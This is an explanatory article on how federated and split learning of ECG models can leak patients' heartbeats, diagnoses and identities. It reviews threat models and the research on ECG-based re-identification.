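# Privacy risks of sharing ECGs and other health signals in collaborative and split machine learning

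## How hospitals train a model together without pooling their ECGs

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, made through electrodes on the skin. Training a computer model to read ECGs takes more recordings than most hospitals have, and privacy law and the limits of patients' consent restrict what hospitals may share with each other. Federated learning and split learning let hospitals train a model together while each keeps its own recordings. In federated learning, each hospital sends out model parameters computed from its recordings; in split learning, it sends out the intermediate values of a neural network. Both methods carry privacy risks because someone who receives these numbers may be able to reconstruct a patient's heartbeat and use it to infer an illness or identify the patient. Other signals from the body, such as the electroencephalogram (EEG),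 which records the brain's electrical activity, raise the same problem.

### What an ECG records, and why one hospital's are not enough

A heartbeat starts as an electrical change that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. Electrodes on the skin pick up a faint trace of this electrical change. A lead is a voltage between points on the body, plotted over time, and each lead shows the heart's electrical activity from one direction. The standard hospital ECG has twelve leads, while a portable recorder may have only one or two.

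A normal heartbeat has three main parts on an ECG. The P wave is a low bump that appears as the electrical change crosses the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex, a sharp spike whose top is the R peak, comes from the ventricles, the larger chambers that pump blood out of the heart. The T wave follows as the ventricles return to electrical rest. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) describes how clinicians read the heart's rate and rhythm, the shapes of these waves and the intervals between them. Clinicians look for irregular rhythms, poor blood supply or enlarged chambers.

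Models trained on enough recordings, sometimes millions, can detect more than that, including weak pumping of the heart and abnormal potassium levels in the blood. One potassium model that Shaulian and colleagues describe was trained on more than 1.5 million ECGs from over 449,000 patients. ECGFounder, a general-purpose model covered in *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026), was trained on 10.77 million ECGs.

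Training ECGs need to be varied as well as numerous, because hospitals differ in their recording devices, patients' ages and routines. *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (2025) starts from the problem that ECG models do worse on data from a new source. For example, a model trained on ECGs from a Japanese hospital to detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle in about one person in 200, scored only 0.79 to 0.82 in the United States, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When three hospitals in the two countries trained a model by federated learning, it scored between 0.90 and 0.96 across the institutions.

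That is one of the better studies. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, reviewed 22 studies, including that one, and found that most were retrospective and that many used public datasets or split one dataset among simulated hospitals. Joint training also does not always benefit the hospital that joins. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, trained models on 122,251 intensive-care stays from three health systems. Federated training performed nearly as well as training on the pooled records, but they still describe achieving a reliable benefit at a given site as an open challenge.

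### A small network that sorts heartbeats

The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database is a standard test set for programs that detect irregular heartbeats. *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005) describes 48 half-hour, two-channel recordings from 47 people, with 360 samples per second. Cardiologists checked and labelled the roughly 110,000 beats. Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, used the database to build a small network that makes a convenient running example. It sorts single beats into five classes: normal beats, two kinds in which the signal reaches one ventricle late (left and right bundle branch block), and two kinds that come too early, from the atria or the ventricles.

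For each beat, the researchers took 100 samples on either side of the R peak, a little over half a second in all, rescaled the values to lie between 0 and 1, and reduced them to the 128 numbers used as input.

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The weights are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a particular input.

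The first two layers here are convolutional, which means that a short filter slides along the signal. With *m* weights *w*, the filter's output at position *i* is

z(i) = w(0)·x(i) + w(1)·x(i+1) + … + w(m−1)·x(i+m−1).

The first layer has 16 such filters, each with seven weights. The second also has 16 filters, each with five weights for every channel it receives. Each filter produces a channel, which is still a time series with its values in the same order as the beat. Two more layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the channels into five scores, and the softmax function converts them to five probabilities.

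The loss is a single number for how wrong the prediction was. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class: about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The gradient is the list of partial derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter or activation, and it gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number changed slightly. Training computes the gradient from the last layer back to the first and moves every weight a small step against it:

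w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w,

where *E* is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Abuadbba and colleagues took 32 beats at a time (a batch) from a training set of 13,245, so one pass through the data, or epoch, takes 414 steps. They ran 400 epochs.

The network classified 98.9% of the test beats correctly. This figure is somewhat inflated because the training and test data probably included beats from the same patients. The researchers pooled all patients' beats and randomly split them in half, apparently without keeping each patient's beats together. All the recordings also come from a single hospital in Boston, and the several hospitals described below are hypothetical.

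### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning at Google for data on mobile phones. The participants that hold data are the clients, and a central server coordinates them. Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 labelled beats and want to train the heartbeat network. One round goes like this:

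1. The server sends every hospital the current weights of the whole network, all layers included.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own beats, for one epoch or several.
3. Each hospital sends back its new weights. Beats, labels and activations stay inside.
4. The server averages the three sets of weights in proportion to the number of beats, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the average is the starting point for the next round.

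With thousands of phones the server would pick a random fraction of them each time. Three hospitals would normally all take part.

Sending updated weights can reveal as much as sending gradients, because the server can subtract the new weights from the ones it sent out. If a hospital takes one plain gradient step on all its data, its new weights are w′ = w − ηg, where η is the learning rate, and the server can recover the gradient exactly as g = (w − w′)/η. After many local steps, the difference is the sum of those steps, which is harder to interpret. In both cases, the message combines the effects of all the beats the hospital trained on.

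### One step of split learning

In split learning the client runs only the first layers and the server runs the rest. The last layer on the client's side is the cut layer. Abuadbba and colleagues cut their network after the second convolutional layer, with one client and one server. Before training, the server tells the client the learning rate, the batch size, the update rule and how to initialise its weights; the client replies with the number of batches. Each training step then has four parts:

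1. The client runs a batch of 32 beats through the two convolutional layers and sends the resulting activations to the server, together with the 32 labels.
2. The server runs the remaining layers, compares the predictions with the labels and computes the loss.
3. The server works backwards through its own layers, updates them, and sends the client the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
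4. The client carries the calculation back through its two layers and updates their weights.

The arithmetic is the same as in an undivided network, and the accuracy came out the same too.

In split learning, the server receives information about each individual heartbeat, whereas a federated server receives a blend of information from many beats. A batch of 32 beats produces 32 separate sets of activations, each with 16 channels. The server receives new activations for every training beat in each epoch, 400 times over the full run, as the client's layers slowly change. After training, a hospital that wants to classify a new patient's beat must still send that beat's activations to the server.

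When several hospitals take part, they take turns training with the same server layers. In some versions, the hospitals also pass the weights of their own layers to one another, so that each benefits from the others' training (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026, *LightSplit*).

### Keeping the labels at the hospital

In the heartbeat example the labels are diagnoses, and in plain split learning the server receives them. In the U-shaped variant, the client keeps the labels and runs the last layers of the network as well as the first. In *Split Ways*, Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023) built a U-shaped network for the same heartbeat data. Each training step requires four messages between client and server. The client sends its activations to the server, which returns the output of its own layers. The client then computes the prediction and the loss, and sends the server the gradient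 of the loss with respect to that output. The server returns the gradient with respect to the client's activations.

The client never sends the labels, but it computes the third message from them, and in a network like this one that message can reveal them. The server outputs the five scores, and the client only applies softmax. If the loss is cross-entropy, the gradient for each score is the predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the true class. For example, if the probabilities are 0.70, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05 and the fourth class is correct, the client sends 0.70, 0.10, 0.05, −0.90 and 0.05 (possibly scaled by the batch size), and the negative entry identifies the diagnosis. If the client keeps a final layer with secret weights, that layer mixes these numbers before the client sends them, which makes the labels harder to infer. However, *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split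 Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists a family of attacks that infer labels from gradients.

The network in *Split Ways* is simpler than the running example. Khan and colleagues removed one layer to limit the computation the server needs to process encrypted activations, and accuracy fell to 92.84%. A follow-up, *A More Secure Split* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023), tested a slightly adapted version on PTB-XL, a larger public ECG collection, where its best test accuracy was 67.36%. Networks of this size are useful for studying leakage but are not yet ready for clinical use.

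### Who might misuse the exchanged values

Most studies of leakage assume an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol but tries to learn about patients from the data the server receives. Abuadbba and colleagues also assume that the server never colludes with a client. Other people could also try to learn about patients, using different information from what the server receives.

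| Who | In federated learning | In split learning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Each hospital's updated weights, every round | Every beat's activations, the labels (in the U-shaped variant, a gradient computed from them), and the server's own layers |
| Server that breaks the protocol | Also the hospitals' responses to weights it has tampered with | Also activations from client layers that it has steered with false gradients |
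| Another hospital | The averaged weights, every round | Gradients for its own beats, and other hospitals' layers where they pass these on |
| Outsider with the trained model | The finished weights, or only the model's answers | The same, provided the outsider gets both halves |

A server that breaks the protocol is more dangerous than one that follows it, particularly in split learning, where the client's layers learn from whatever gradients the server sends back. In the attack that Shabbir and colleagues call feature-space hijacking, the server stops training a classifier and instead trains the client's layers to produce outputs that the server can already invert.

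How much one hospital can learn about another depends on how many take part. If there are only two and each knows the proportions used in the average, either can subtract its own weighted share and recover the other's weights exactly. With three or more, a hospital can recover only a combination of the others' weights. In split learning, a dishonest hospital can do more harm by helping the server. If the hospitals share the same layers, one of them can give the server the weights for those layers, which the server isn't supposed to have. The server can then run trial heartbeats through the layers until the output matches what another hospital sent.

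An outsider does not see what the hospitals exchange during training and can only examine the finished model for traces of the people in its training data. Federated learning leaves every hospital with a complete copy of the model, so there are more copies an outsider could examine.

### What the proponents promised

McMahan and colleagues presented federated learning as "focused collection", the principle of taking only the data that a purpose requires, which comes from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy. Each update is used to improve one model, and the server can then discard it. An update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The researchers cautioned that participants must still trust the server to some extent, and that the privacy benefit depends on what the updates contain. For a simple model of text, for example, the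 non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

In *Split learning for health*, Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) said split learning would let hospitals collaborate without sharing raw patient data or details of the model. They proposed the U-shaped variant for cases where the labels, such as disease status, are also sensitive. They measured accuracy, computation and data transfer, but did not test what the activations disclose. On a standard set of small photographs with 100 clients, each client needed 0.15 teraflops of computation, compared with 29.4 for federated learning. In a separate comparison, with a different network and set of photographs, each of 100 clients exchanged 6 gigabytes of data, compared with 3 for federated learning. With 500 clients, split learning required half as much data transfer as federated learning.

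In split learning, the server can sometimes see the heartbeat in the activations it receives. Abuadbba and colleagues found in 2020 that some channels of their heartbeat network look much like the heartbeat itself. This weakened the main argument for the method's privacy, which was that the server cannot run the client's layers in reverse without their weights. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) still found split learning as accurate as federated learning on five health datasets and less open to inversion, the recovery of inputs from exchanged values. More recent work on ECGs tends to assume that exchanged values leak information. *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (2026) treats federated updates as exploitable by an honest-but-curious server and has the hospitals encrypt them before sending them.

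## What an ECG reveals about a person

How much harm a leak can do depends on what the recording contains. The argument that physiological recordings are especially sensitive has five premises, which for the ECG run as follows:

1. An ECG shows illness, including illness that no doctor has diagnosed.
2. Trained models can estimate things from an ECG that a clinician cannot see in it, such as the patient's age, sex, pumping function and risk of death.
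3. Every person's ECG has a pattern of its own.
4. Nobody can replace that pattern after a leak.
5. Clinics, smartwatches and insurers all record ECGs, so many organisations hold copies.

There is strong evidence that an ECG can reveal hidden illness and be used for prediction, but it is less clear how distinctive a person's ECG pattern is and how long it lasts.

### Illness that nobody has diagnosed

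Cardiologists can see some illnesses directly in the trace, such as the bundle branch blocks that make up two of the five classes in the heartbeat network. Models can detect others. EchoNext, a model from Columbia University and the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian, screens ECGs for structural heart disease, such as faulty valves or weakened muscle. Doctors normally diagnose these conditions with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

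An ECG can contain signs of structural heart disease before any scan has shown it. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* (2025), researchers trained EchoNext on more than 1.2 million ECGs, each paired with a scan, from 230,000 patients. They then ran it on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 people who had never had a scan, and it flagged more than 7,500. The patients' doctors did not know about the flags. Over the next year, 55% of the flagged patients had a first scan anyway, and nearly three-quarters of those patients, roughly 3,000 people, turned out to have structural heart disease.

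A model can also detect a rhythm disorder from an ECG recorded while the rhythm is normal. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) describes a network trained on nearly 650,000 ECGs to recognise atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can come and go, from recordings made between episodes. Researchers are also studying ECGs for signs of conditions outside the heart. *Electrocardiogram Embeddings Beyond Chronological Age for Prediagnostic Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* (2026) concerns signs of dementia that precede a diagnosis.

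### Age, sex, pumping function and risk of death

Most prediction studies report an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

*The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) used 1,169,387 ECGs from 189,542 patients at one Boston hospital. The best model estimated age with an average error of 7.5 years. Guessing the average age for every patient would give an average error of about 13 years, if the patients' ages follow a bell curve. The AUC was 0.94 for predicting sex and 0.87 for predicting death within five years.

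A single heartbeat contains most of this information. When the researchers reduced each ten-second recording to one typical beat, the error in age rose only to 7.6 years, and the AUC was 0.93 for sex and 0.84 for death. After they compressed the beat to 80 numbers, a model could still estimate age to within 8.4 years on average and sex with an AUC of 0.91. In split learning, a client may send activations one beat at a time, but the shortness of the signal alone offers little protection. These figures may not apply to the heartbeat network in the running example, which receives about half a second from one channel, because the beats in this study lasted 1.2 seconds and came from eight leads.

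Sex prediction also works at hospitals that supplied no training data. Karabayir, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Electrocardiographic sex index*, trained a model on ECGs from a US medical centre that had records of 754,761 patients. No patient had recordings in both the training data and the test data. The AUC was 0.947 for new patients from the same centre and 0.916 for 10,646 patients from two hospitals in China. Sex is harder to predict in children. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* (2026), which covers 29,408 normal ECGs, the AUC was about 0.95 for teenagers and young adults but 0.65 to 0.82 for children aged 12 and under.

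An ECG can also reveal weak pumping, which is a more serious matter. Ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves it with each beat, and a value of 40% or less means the heart pumps weakly. In *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested an ECG-only program on 13,960 patients from four US sites. Its AUC was 0.92, and it flagged 84.5% of the patients with weak pumping and cleared 83.6% of the rest.

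Even so, most of the flagged patients did not have the condition, because it is uncommon. The program flagged about 926 of the 1,096 patients who had it, and about 2,110 of the 12,864 who did not. The probability that a flagged patient had weak pumping was therefore

926 / (926 + 2,110) ≈ 30.5%.

A patient picked at random had a 7.9% chance of having the condition, and a patient whom the program cleared had a 1.6% chance. All these patients had a heart scan within 30 days of the ECG, so many of their doctors probably suspected a problem. If only 2% of a population had the condition, about one in ten people flagged by the program would have it, assuming the same error rates.

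Other tests have produced similar results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (2026) pools five studies with 101,875 patients, including Carter and colleagues' study, and finds that the models detected 86% of cases and correctly cleared 79% of the other patients. Some false alarms are also early warnings, since Shaulian and colleagues report that patients whom a model flagged despite normal heart pumping were more likely to develop weak pumping later.

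*Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* (Musa and Musa, 2026) reviewed 13 studies with about 5.9 million patients, though some of the datasets overlap. The models' scores for predicting death, on the same scale as the AUC, ranged from 0.70 to 0.89. The lowest score came from surgical patients at a Swiss hospital, and the same model had scored 0.83 where its developers first tested it. Another model predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.85 even among patients whose ECGs had been judged normal.

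Models can predict death from an ECG partly because they can estimate age from it, and older people are more likely to die. But after adjusting for age and sex, a Taiwanese study covered by the review found that high-risk patients died at about 14 times the rate of low-risk patients over ten years.

Clinicians can see some of this themselves. Patlatzoglou and colleagues' model linked greater age to lower QRS spikes and longer intervals, which cardiologists already know about. In a comparison with 13 cardiologists, EchoNext correctly identified 77% of structural heart problems, while the cardiologists identified 64%. Models have an advantage because they can combine many faint signs. A hospital therefore cannot tell by looking at an ECG what private information it discloses.

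### A personal pattern that many organisations hold

The shape of an ECG trace varies from person to person because hearts differ in size, position and electrical behaviour. *Privacy-Preserving ECG Data Analysis with Differential Privacy* (2024) compares the ECG with the fingerprint, face and iris as a means of identification. In *REAN* (2026), Ki, Park and colleagues trained a model that picked the right person out of 186 in 96% of cases, using eight seconds of ECG. The model had already trained on other recordings of the same people, and recognising someone years later in a much larger group is harder.

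A leaked ECG could help to identify a person's later recordings, because people cannot replace their heartbeat as they can a leaked password. A pacemaker or an operation may alter the trace, but these are not practical ways to protect privacy.

NewYork-Presbyterian cites an estimate of 400 million ECGs worldwide in 2025. Smartwatches record more, and their single lead is enough for some predictions. *Leveraging AI-enhanced digital health with consumer devices for scalable cardiovascular screening* (2025) describes a study that enrolled more than 2,400 people remotely and detected weak heart pumping from Apple Watch ECGs with an AUC of 0.88. Only 16 of the people tested had the condition, so the AUC is imprecise. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 12 of those 16 had few or no symptoms.

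There is less evidence about insurers. *The Added Value of Medical Testing in Underwriting Life Insurance* (2015) explains that life insurers ask for more medical evidence when the applicant is older or the insured sum is larger. This evidence ranges from a health declaration to an examination with laboratory tests. Some insurers also ask for an ECG, but it is unclear how many ECGs they hold.

### Three kinds of harm

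**Disclosure of a health fact** means that someone learns about a person's illness without permission. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* describes a man who went to a NewYork-Presbyterian emergency room in February 2025 with worsening shortness of breath. The staff told him he had an asthma flare-up and sent him home. A model called EchoNext later flagged his ECG, a scan led to a diagnosis of heart failure, and he eventually received a heart transplant. The discovery saved his life, but an insurer with the same ECG and the same model could have suspected heart disease before he did and refused to cover him.

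Even a recipient with a good reason to hold ECGs can infer attributes that nobody meant to share. If a hospital removes names, ages and sexes from its ECGs and sends them to a company testing software for irregular heartbeats, the company can still estimate the patients' ages and sexes. Lynch (2026), in *Researchers unveil method for safeguarding privacy of electrocardiograms*, reports that researchers at the University of Kansas are concerned about this because companies and medical institutions often share ECGs. Hiding one attribute may not be enough. *Challenges of identification and anonymity in time-continuous data from medical environments* (2025) points out that a method for hiding sex leaves age untouched, and that a predicted disease can be a clue to the patient's sex.

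**Disclosure of identity** means that someone works out who a recording came from. For example, a person who has a colleague's named ECG might find the same pattern in a research dataset and learn that the colleague took part and what diagnoses the dataset lists for them. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, use "pseudo-reidentification" for an earlier stage, in which a model can single out a person's pattern but nobody has yet connected it to a name.

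These harms need different defences. Removing names makes identification harder, but a model can still estimate age or illness from the signal. Hiding the personal pattern does not protect a patient whose name is sent with the data, as it might be when a hospital sends activations to a server for a diagnosis. A server operator who detects heart failure in an unnamed heartbeat cannot use that against a particular person until the heartbeat is linked to a name. Wrong guesses can also do harm. An insurer that relied on the flags in Carter and colleagues' study would have misjudged about seven in ten of the flagged patients.

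### Comparison with other biometric and health data

| Data | Permanence | Health content | Ease of covert capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | Partly stable; changes with age, illness and treatment | High: current heart disease, and estimates of future risk | Low: electrodes must touch the skin |
| Fingerprint | Very stable in adults | Very low | High: people leave prints on objects |
| Genome | Almost fixed for life | High: inherited conditions and risks, including those of relatives | Moderate: people shed DNA, but reading it takes a laboratory |
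| Face image | Recognisable for years, with gradual ageing | Limited: apparent age and some visible conditions | Very high: a camera works at a distance |
| EEG | Partly stable; varies with alertness, activity and medication | High: epilepsy, sleep and other brain states | Low: electrodes normally sit on the scalp |

The genome is the closest comparison to the ECG because it also both identifies a person and reveals information about their health. Genomic data stays relevant for longer and also exposes relatives, but it reveals less about how ill a person is today. Fingerprints and faces are much easier to capture than an ECG and reveal far less about health. The EEG resembles the ECG in these respects, and models can also recover personal attributes from it.

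Radar may make heart signals easier to capture covertly. In *Sex and age estimation from cardiac signals captured via radar*, Foronda-Pascual, Camara and Peris-Lopez (2025) used reflected radio waves to measure the small chest movements that a heartbeat causes. Their model identified a person's sex with 78.4% accuracy and chose between two age groups with 72.8% accuracy. The study had only 30 subjects, and radar does not capture the electrical signal that an ECG records. For now, the main risk comes from recordings that clinics and companies already hold.

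### Does the pattern last, and who could match it?

ECGs change as people age, which is one objection to treating them as reliable identifiers. Karabayir and colleagues found that women's ECGs look slightly more typically male with age, and men's slightly more typically female. Age-related changes can themselves disclose something about health. In *Explainable AI associates ECG aging effects with increased cardiovascular risk* (2025), people whose ECGs looked older than their actual age had a 41% higher rate of death over 21 years.

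Average changes in ECGs across a population do not show whether people can still be identified years later, because each person's ECG could change and still differ from everyone else's. Settling this would require recordings of the same people many years apart, including some from before and after a heart attack, and a test of whether a model could find each person among many thousands. If recognition fell sharply with time, a leaked ECG would gradually become harder to link to the person, though it would still show what illness they had when it was recorded.

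The other objection is that few people have a named ECG to compare with an unnamed one. Hallaj and colleagues note that researchers publish de-identified ECGs because they consider a link to a name unlikely. Hallaj and colleagues also think outsiders are very unlikely to re-identify people at present, but warn that technology may make it easier.

The objection is weaker for hospitals that train a model together, because they hold large stores of named ECGs and patients sometimes move between them. A device maker that runs the server may also have such a store. To settle the question, researchers would need to count how many people appear in both a named collection and an unnamed one. They would also need to try the matching with a collection that a hospital or watch company actually holds, and report how many people they named correctly and how many incorrectly.

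## How reliably a person can be recognised from an ECG

Many patients have several ECGs in the archives of large hospitals, sometimes recorded decades apart. Researchers can hide the names and test whether a model matches each ECG to the right patient. Models do this far better than chance, even among more than 100,000 patients. They are less accurate when the archive is larger or the recordings are further apart in time, and some heart diseases make a patient harder to recognise.

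### Verification and identification

In verification, a model decides whether two ECGs come from the same person. A smartwatch company might use it to check that a recording comes from the watch's owner. In identification, the model searches a set of stored ECGs, called a gallery, for the person who produced a new recording. Putting a name to an unnamed ECG is a form of identification. Meltzer and Luengo (2025), in *ECG-Based Biometric Recognition*, take their definitions of these terms from an international standard and warn that researchers often use them loosely.

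For both tasks, the model turns each ECG into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, and measures how close two embeddings are. In verification, it accepts a pair only if the two embeddings are closer than a threshold. Accepting a pair from two different people is a false acceptance, and rejecting a pair from the same person is a false rejection. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Another measure is the share of same-person pairs the model accepts at a fixed false acceptance rate, such as one in 1,000. The usual measure for identification is rank-1 success, the share of searches in which the closest ECG in the gallery belongs to the right person.

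Scagnetto (2026), in *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale*, reported results for about 20,000 patients of a hospital group in Trieste, Italy. The equal error rate was 2.53%. With false acceptances held to one in 1,000, the model accepted 90.8% of genuine pairs, and at one in 10,000 it accepted 82.0%. The right person ranked first in 81.2% of searches and in the top ten in 91.0%.

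Even a low error rate can produce many false matches in a search that compares one ECG with many others. At an error rate of 2.53%, comparing one ECG with those of 20,000 other people would produce about 500 false matches. At one in 1,000 there would be about 20, and at one in 10,000 about two.

### How a model learns to recognise people it has never seen

An ordinary classifier, such as the heartbeat network, can only assign classes it was trained on, but a recognition model has to work for people who were not in its training data. Researchers therefore train it to place ECGs of the same person close together and ECGs of different people far apart, and they test it on new patients.

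One way to do this is the triplet loss. The network processes three ECGs with the same weights: an anchor, another ECG from the same person (the positive) and an ECG from someone else (the negative). If D is the distance between two embeddings, the loss is

L = max(0, D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + α),

where α is a margin that the researchers choose. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the positive lies 0.8 from the anchor and the negative lies 1.0 from it. The negative is already farther away, but not by the full margin, so the loss is 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.3. Training then pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away. Most random triplets soon reach a loss of zero and teach the network nothing, so researchers pick hard ones, in which the stranger's ECG looks deceptively similar.

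ArcFace, a method from face recognition, compares each ECG with all the training patients at once. Every training patient has a direction in the space of embeddings, and the score for a patient is s·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the ECG's embedding and that patient's direction, and s is a scaling factor. For the correct patient only, ArcFace adds a margin m to the angle:

score of the correct patient = s·cos(θ + m).

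The scores then go through softmax and cross-entropy, as in the heartbeat network. Suppose s = 32, m = 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), and an ECG's embedding lies 40 degrees from its own patient's direction and 60 degrees from another patient's. Without the margin, the correct patient would score 24.5 and the other 16. The margin lowers the correct patient's score to 11.7, below the other patient's, so training keeps moving the embedding towards its own patient's direction. After training, the researchers discard the training patients' directions and keep the network, which can produce embeddings for anyone.

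### Finding one patient among 20,000 ECGs

*Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data* (Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues, 2025) describes a triplet-loss model built with 864,283 ECGs from 72,455 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers reduced each ten-second recording to one typical beat in eight leads, which the model turned into 128 numbers. No patient was in both the training and the test data.

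In verification, the model correctly judged whether two ECGs came from the same patient in 91.68% of roughly 5.4 million test pairs. Half of the pairs were from the same patient and half were from different patients. The model accepted 89.8% of the same-patient pairs and rejected 93.6% of the different-patient pairs.

The researchers then simulated the "motivated intruder" test from guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The intruder has one ECG from a known person and searches a set of unnamed ECGs that contains exactly one other from that person. The search succeeds if that other ECG is the closest match.

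| ECGs in the set | Guessing | ECG alone | ECG and sex | ECG, sex and age decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 91.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 62.6% | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 60.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 40.0% | 43.1% | 54.7% |

Success roughly halved as the set grew 200-fold, but it would have fallen much faster if every patient were equally hard to recognise. A success rate of 79.2% among 100 ECGs corresponds to a chance of about 0.24% that any given stranger's ECG is a closer match than the patient's own. If that chance were the same for every patient, success among 1,000 ECGs would be about 10%, not 62.6%. Patients must therefore differ a great deal in how recognisable they are. The model still picks the right ECG out of 20,000 for about two in five patients, and the average success rate understates the risk to them.

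Knowing the person's sex rules out about half of the 20,000 candidates and raised success from 40.0% to 43.1%. Halving the set at random raised it more, to 45.0%. Sex probably helped less because an ECG already shows it, so the model had ranked most people of the other sex low. Knowing the age decade alone helped more than either, raising success to 51.3%.

An intruder could also estimate which matches to trust. A match is probably right if the closest ECG is much closer than the second closest. Macierzanka and colleagues used separate patients to set a cut-off for this difference, aiming for 95% certainty. In sets of 1,000 ECGs, 28.9% of searches passed the cut-off, and 98.7% of those found the right person. Of the remaining searches, 48.0% found the right person.

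Macierzanka and colleagues concluded that datasets of up to about 1,000 people may fail the intruder test, while larger databases may not be at immediate risk. They did not test the model on data from another hospital.

### Other hospitals and larger galleries

A second study by Scagnetto (2026), in *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception*, applied a model trained on 11,647 patients from Trieste to two American ECG collections. For each ECG, the model searched all the others for recordings from the same patient.

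Rank-1 success was 95.1% for 20,716 other patients from Trieste. It was 82.9% for 63,895 patients in MIMIC-IV-ECG, a public collection from the Boston hospital that also supplied Macierzanka and colleagues' data. It was 68.8% for 118,756 patients of Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, whose ECGs are in the Harvard-Emory ECG Database (HEEDB). The decline is only partly due to the unfamiliar hospitals. The American galleries were also larger, and Scagnetto had removed unusual ECGs from the Trieste data and kept only recordings from one model of machine.

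Scagnetto also varied the gallery size within the HEEDB data. With two ECGs per patient, rank-1 success fell from 75.2% for 500 patients to 65.5% for 7,000. With seven ECGs per patient, it fell only from 92.2% to 87.7%, because a search can succeed by finding any of the person's other recordings. A hospital that has followed a patient for years is therefore more likely to recognise that patient than someone who has obtained a single ECG.

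A model can exceed the 40% that Macierzanka and colleagues reported. Using one pair of ECGs per patient, recorded about a year apart, Scagnetto's model identified 78.5% of 14,521 patients in the Boston collection. Macierzanka and colleagues' model found 45.0% among 10,000 ECGs from the same hospital. The comparison is inexact, since Macierzanka and colleagues included only patients with at least four ECGs, who were probably sicker. Scagnetto's network also received more data, with all twelve leads for the full ten seconds. The choice of network seems to matter a lot too. On Trieste test sets of the same size, rank-1 success rose from 81.2% in the first study to 95.1% in the second, though the searches may not have followed the same procedure.

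A person can be recognised from an ECG's measurements without the waveform. In the first study, Scagnetto gave a model only 13 standard measurements, such as the heart rate and the durations of the waves, and it ranked the right patient first in 35.0% of searches among about 20,000 people. A hospital that published these measurements but withheld the traces would still expose many of its patients. With recordings at 250 samples per second instead of 1,000, the waveform model did worse but still ranked the right patient first in 65.1% of searches.

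### Years, illness and exercise

To measure the effect of time, Scagnetto kept the number of patients constant and varied the gap between the two recordings:

| Gap between recordings | MIMIC (14,521 patients) | HEEDB (14,763 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78.5% | 68.6% |
| 2 years | 74.7% | 64.5% |
| 3 years | 71.6% | 60.5% |
| 4 years | 68.3% | 57.8% |
| 5 years | 64.3% | 55.6% |

After five years, the model still identified more than half of the patients. The patients with a five-year gap may not be the same people as those with a one-year gap, so differences in health between the two groups may account for some of the decline in recognition.

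There is less evidence for longer periods. Mangold, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the potential of artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram biometrics*, studied 971,337 ECGs from 97,388 patients of the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Their model gives each pair of ECGs a similarity score between 0 and 1. For two ECGs from the same patient, the median score fell from 0.99 to 0.63 as the time between them grew from about one year to 35 years. Comparing a new ECG with several earlier ones partly offset this drop. Children were harder to recognise than adults, probably because their hearts change quickly.

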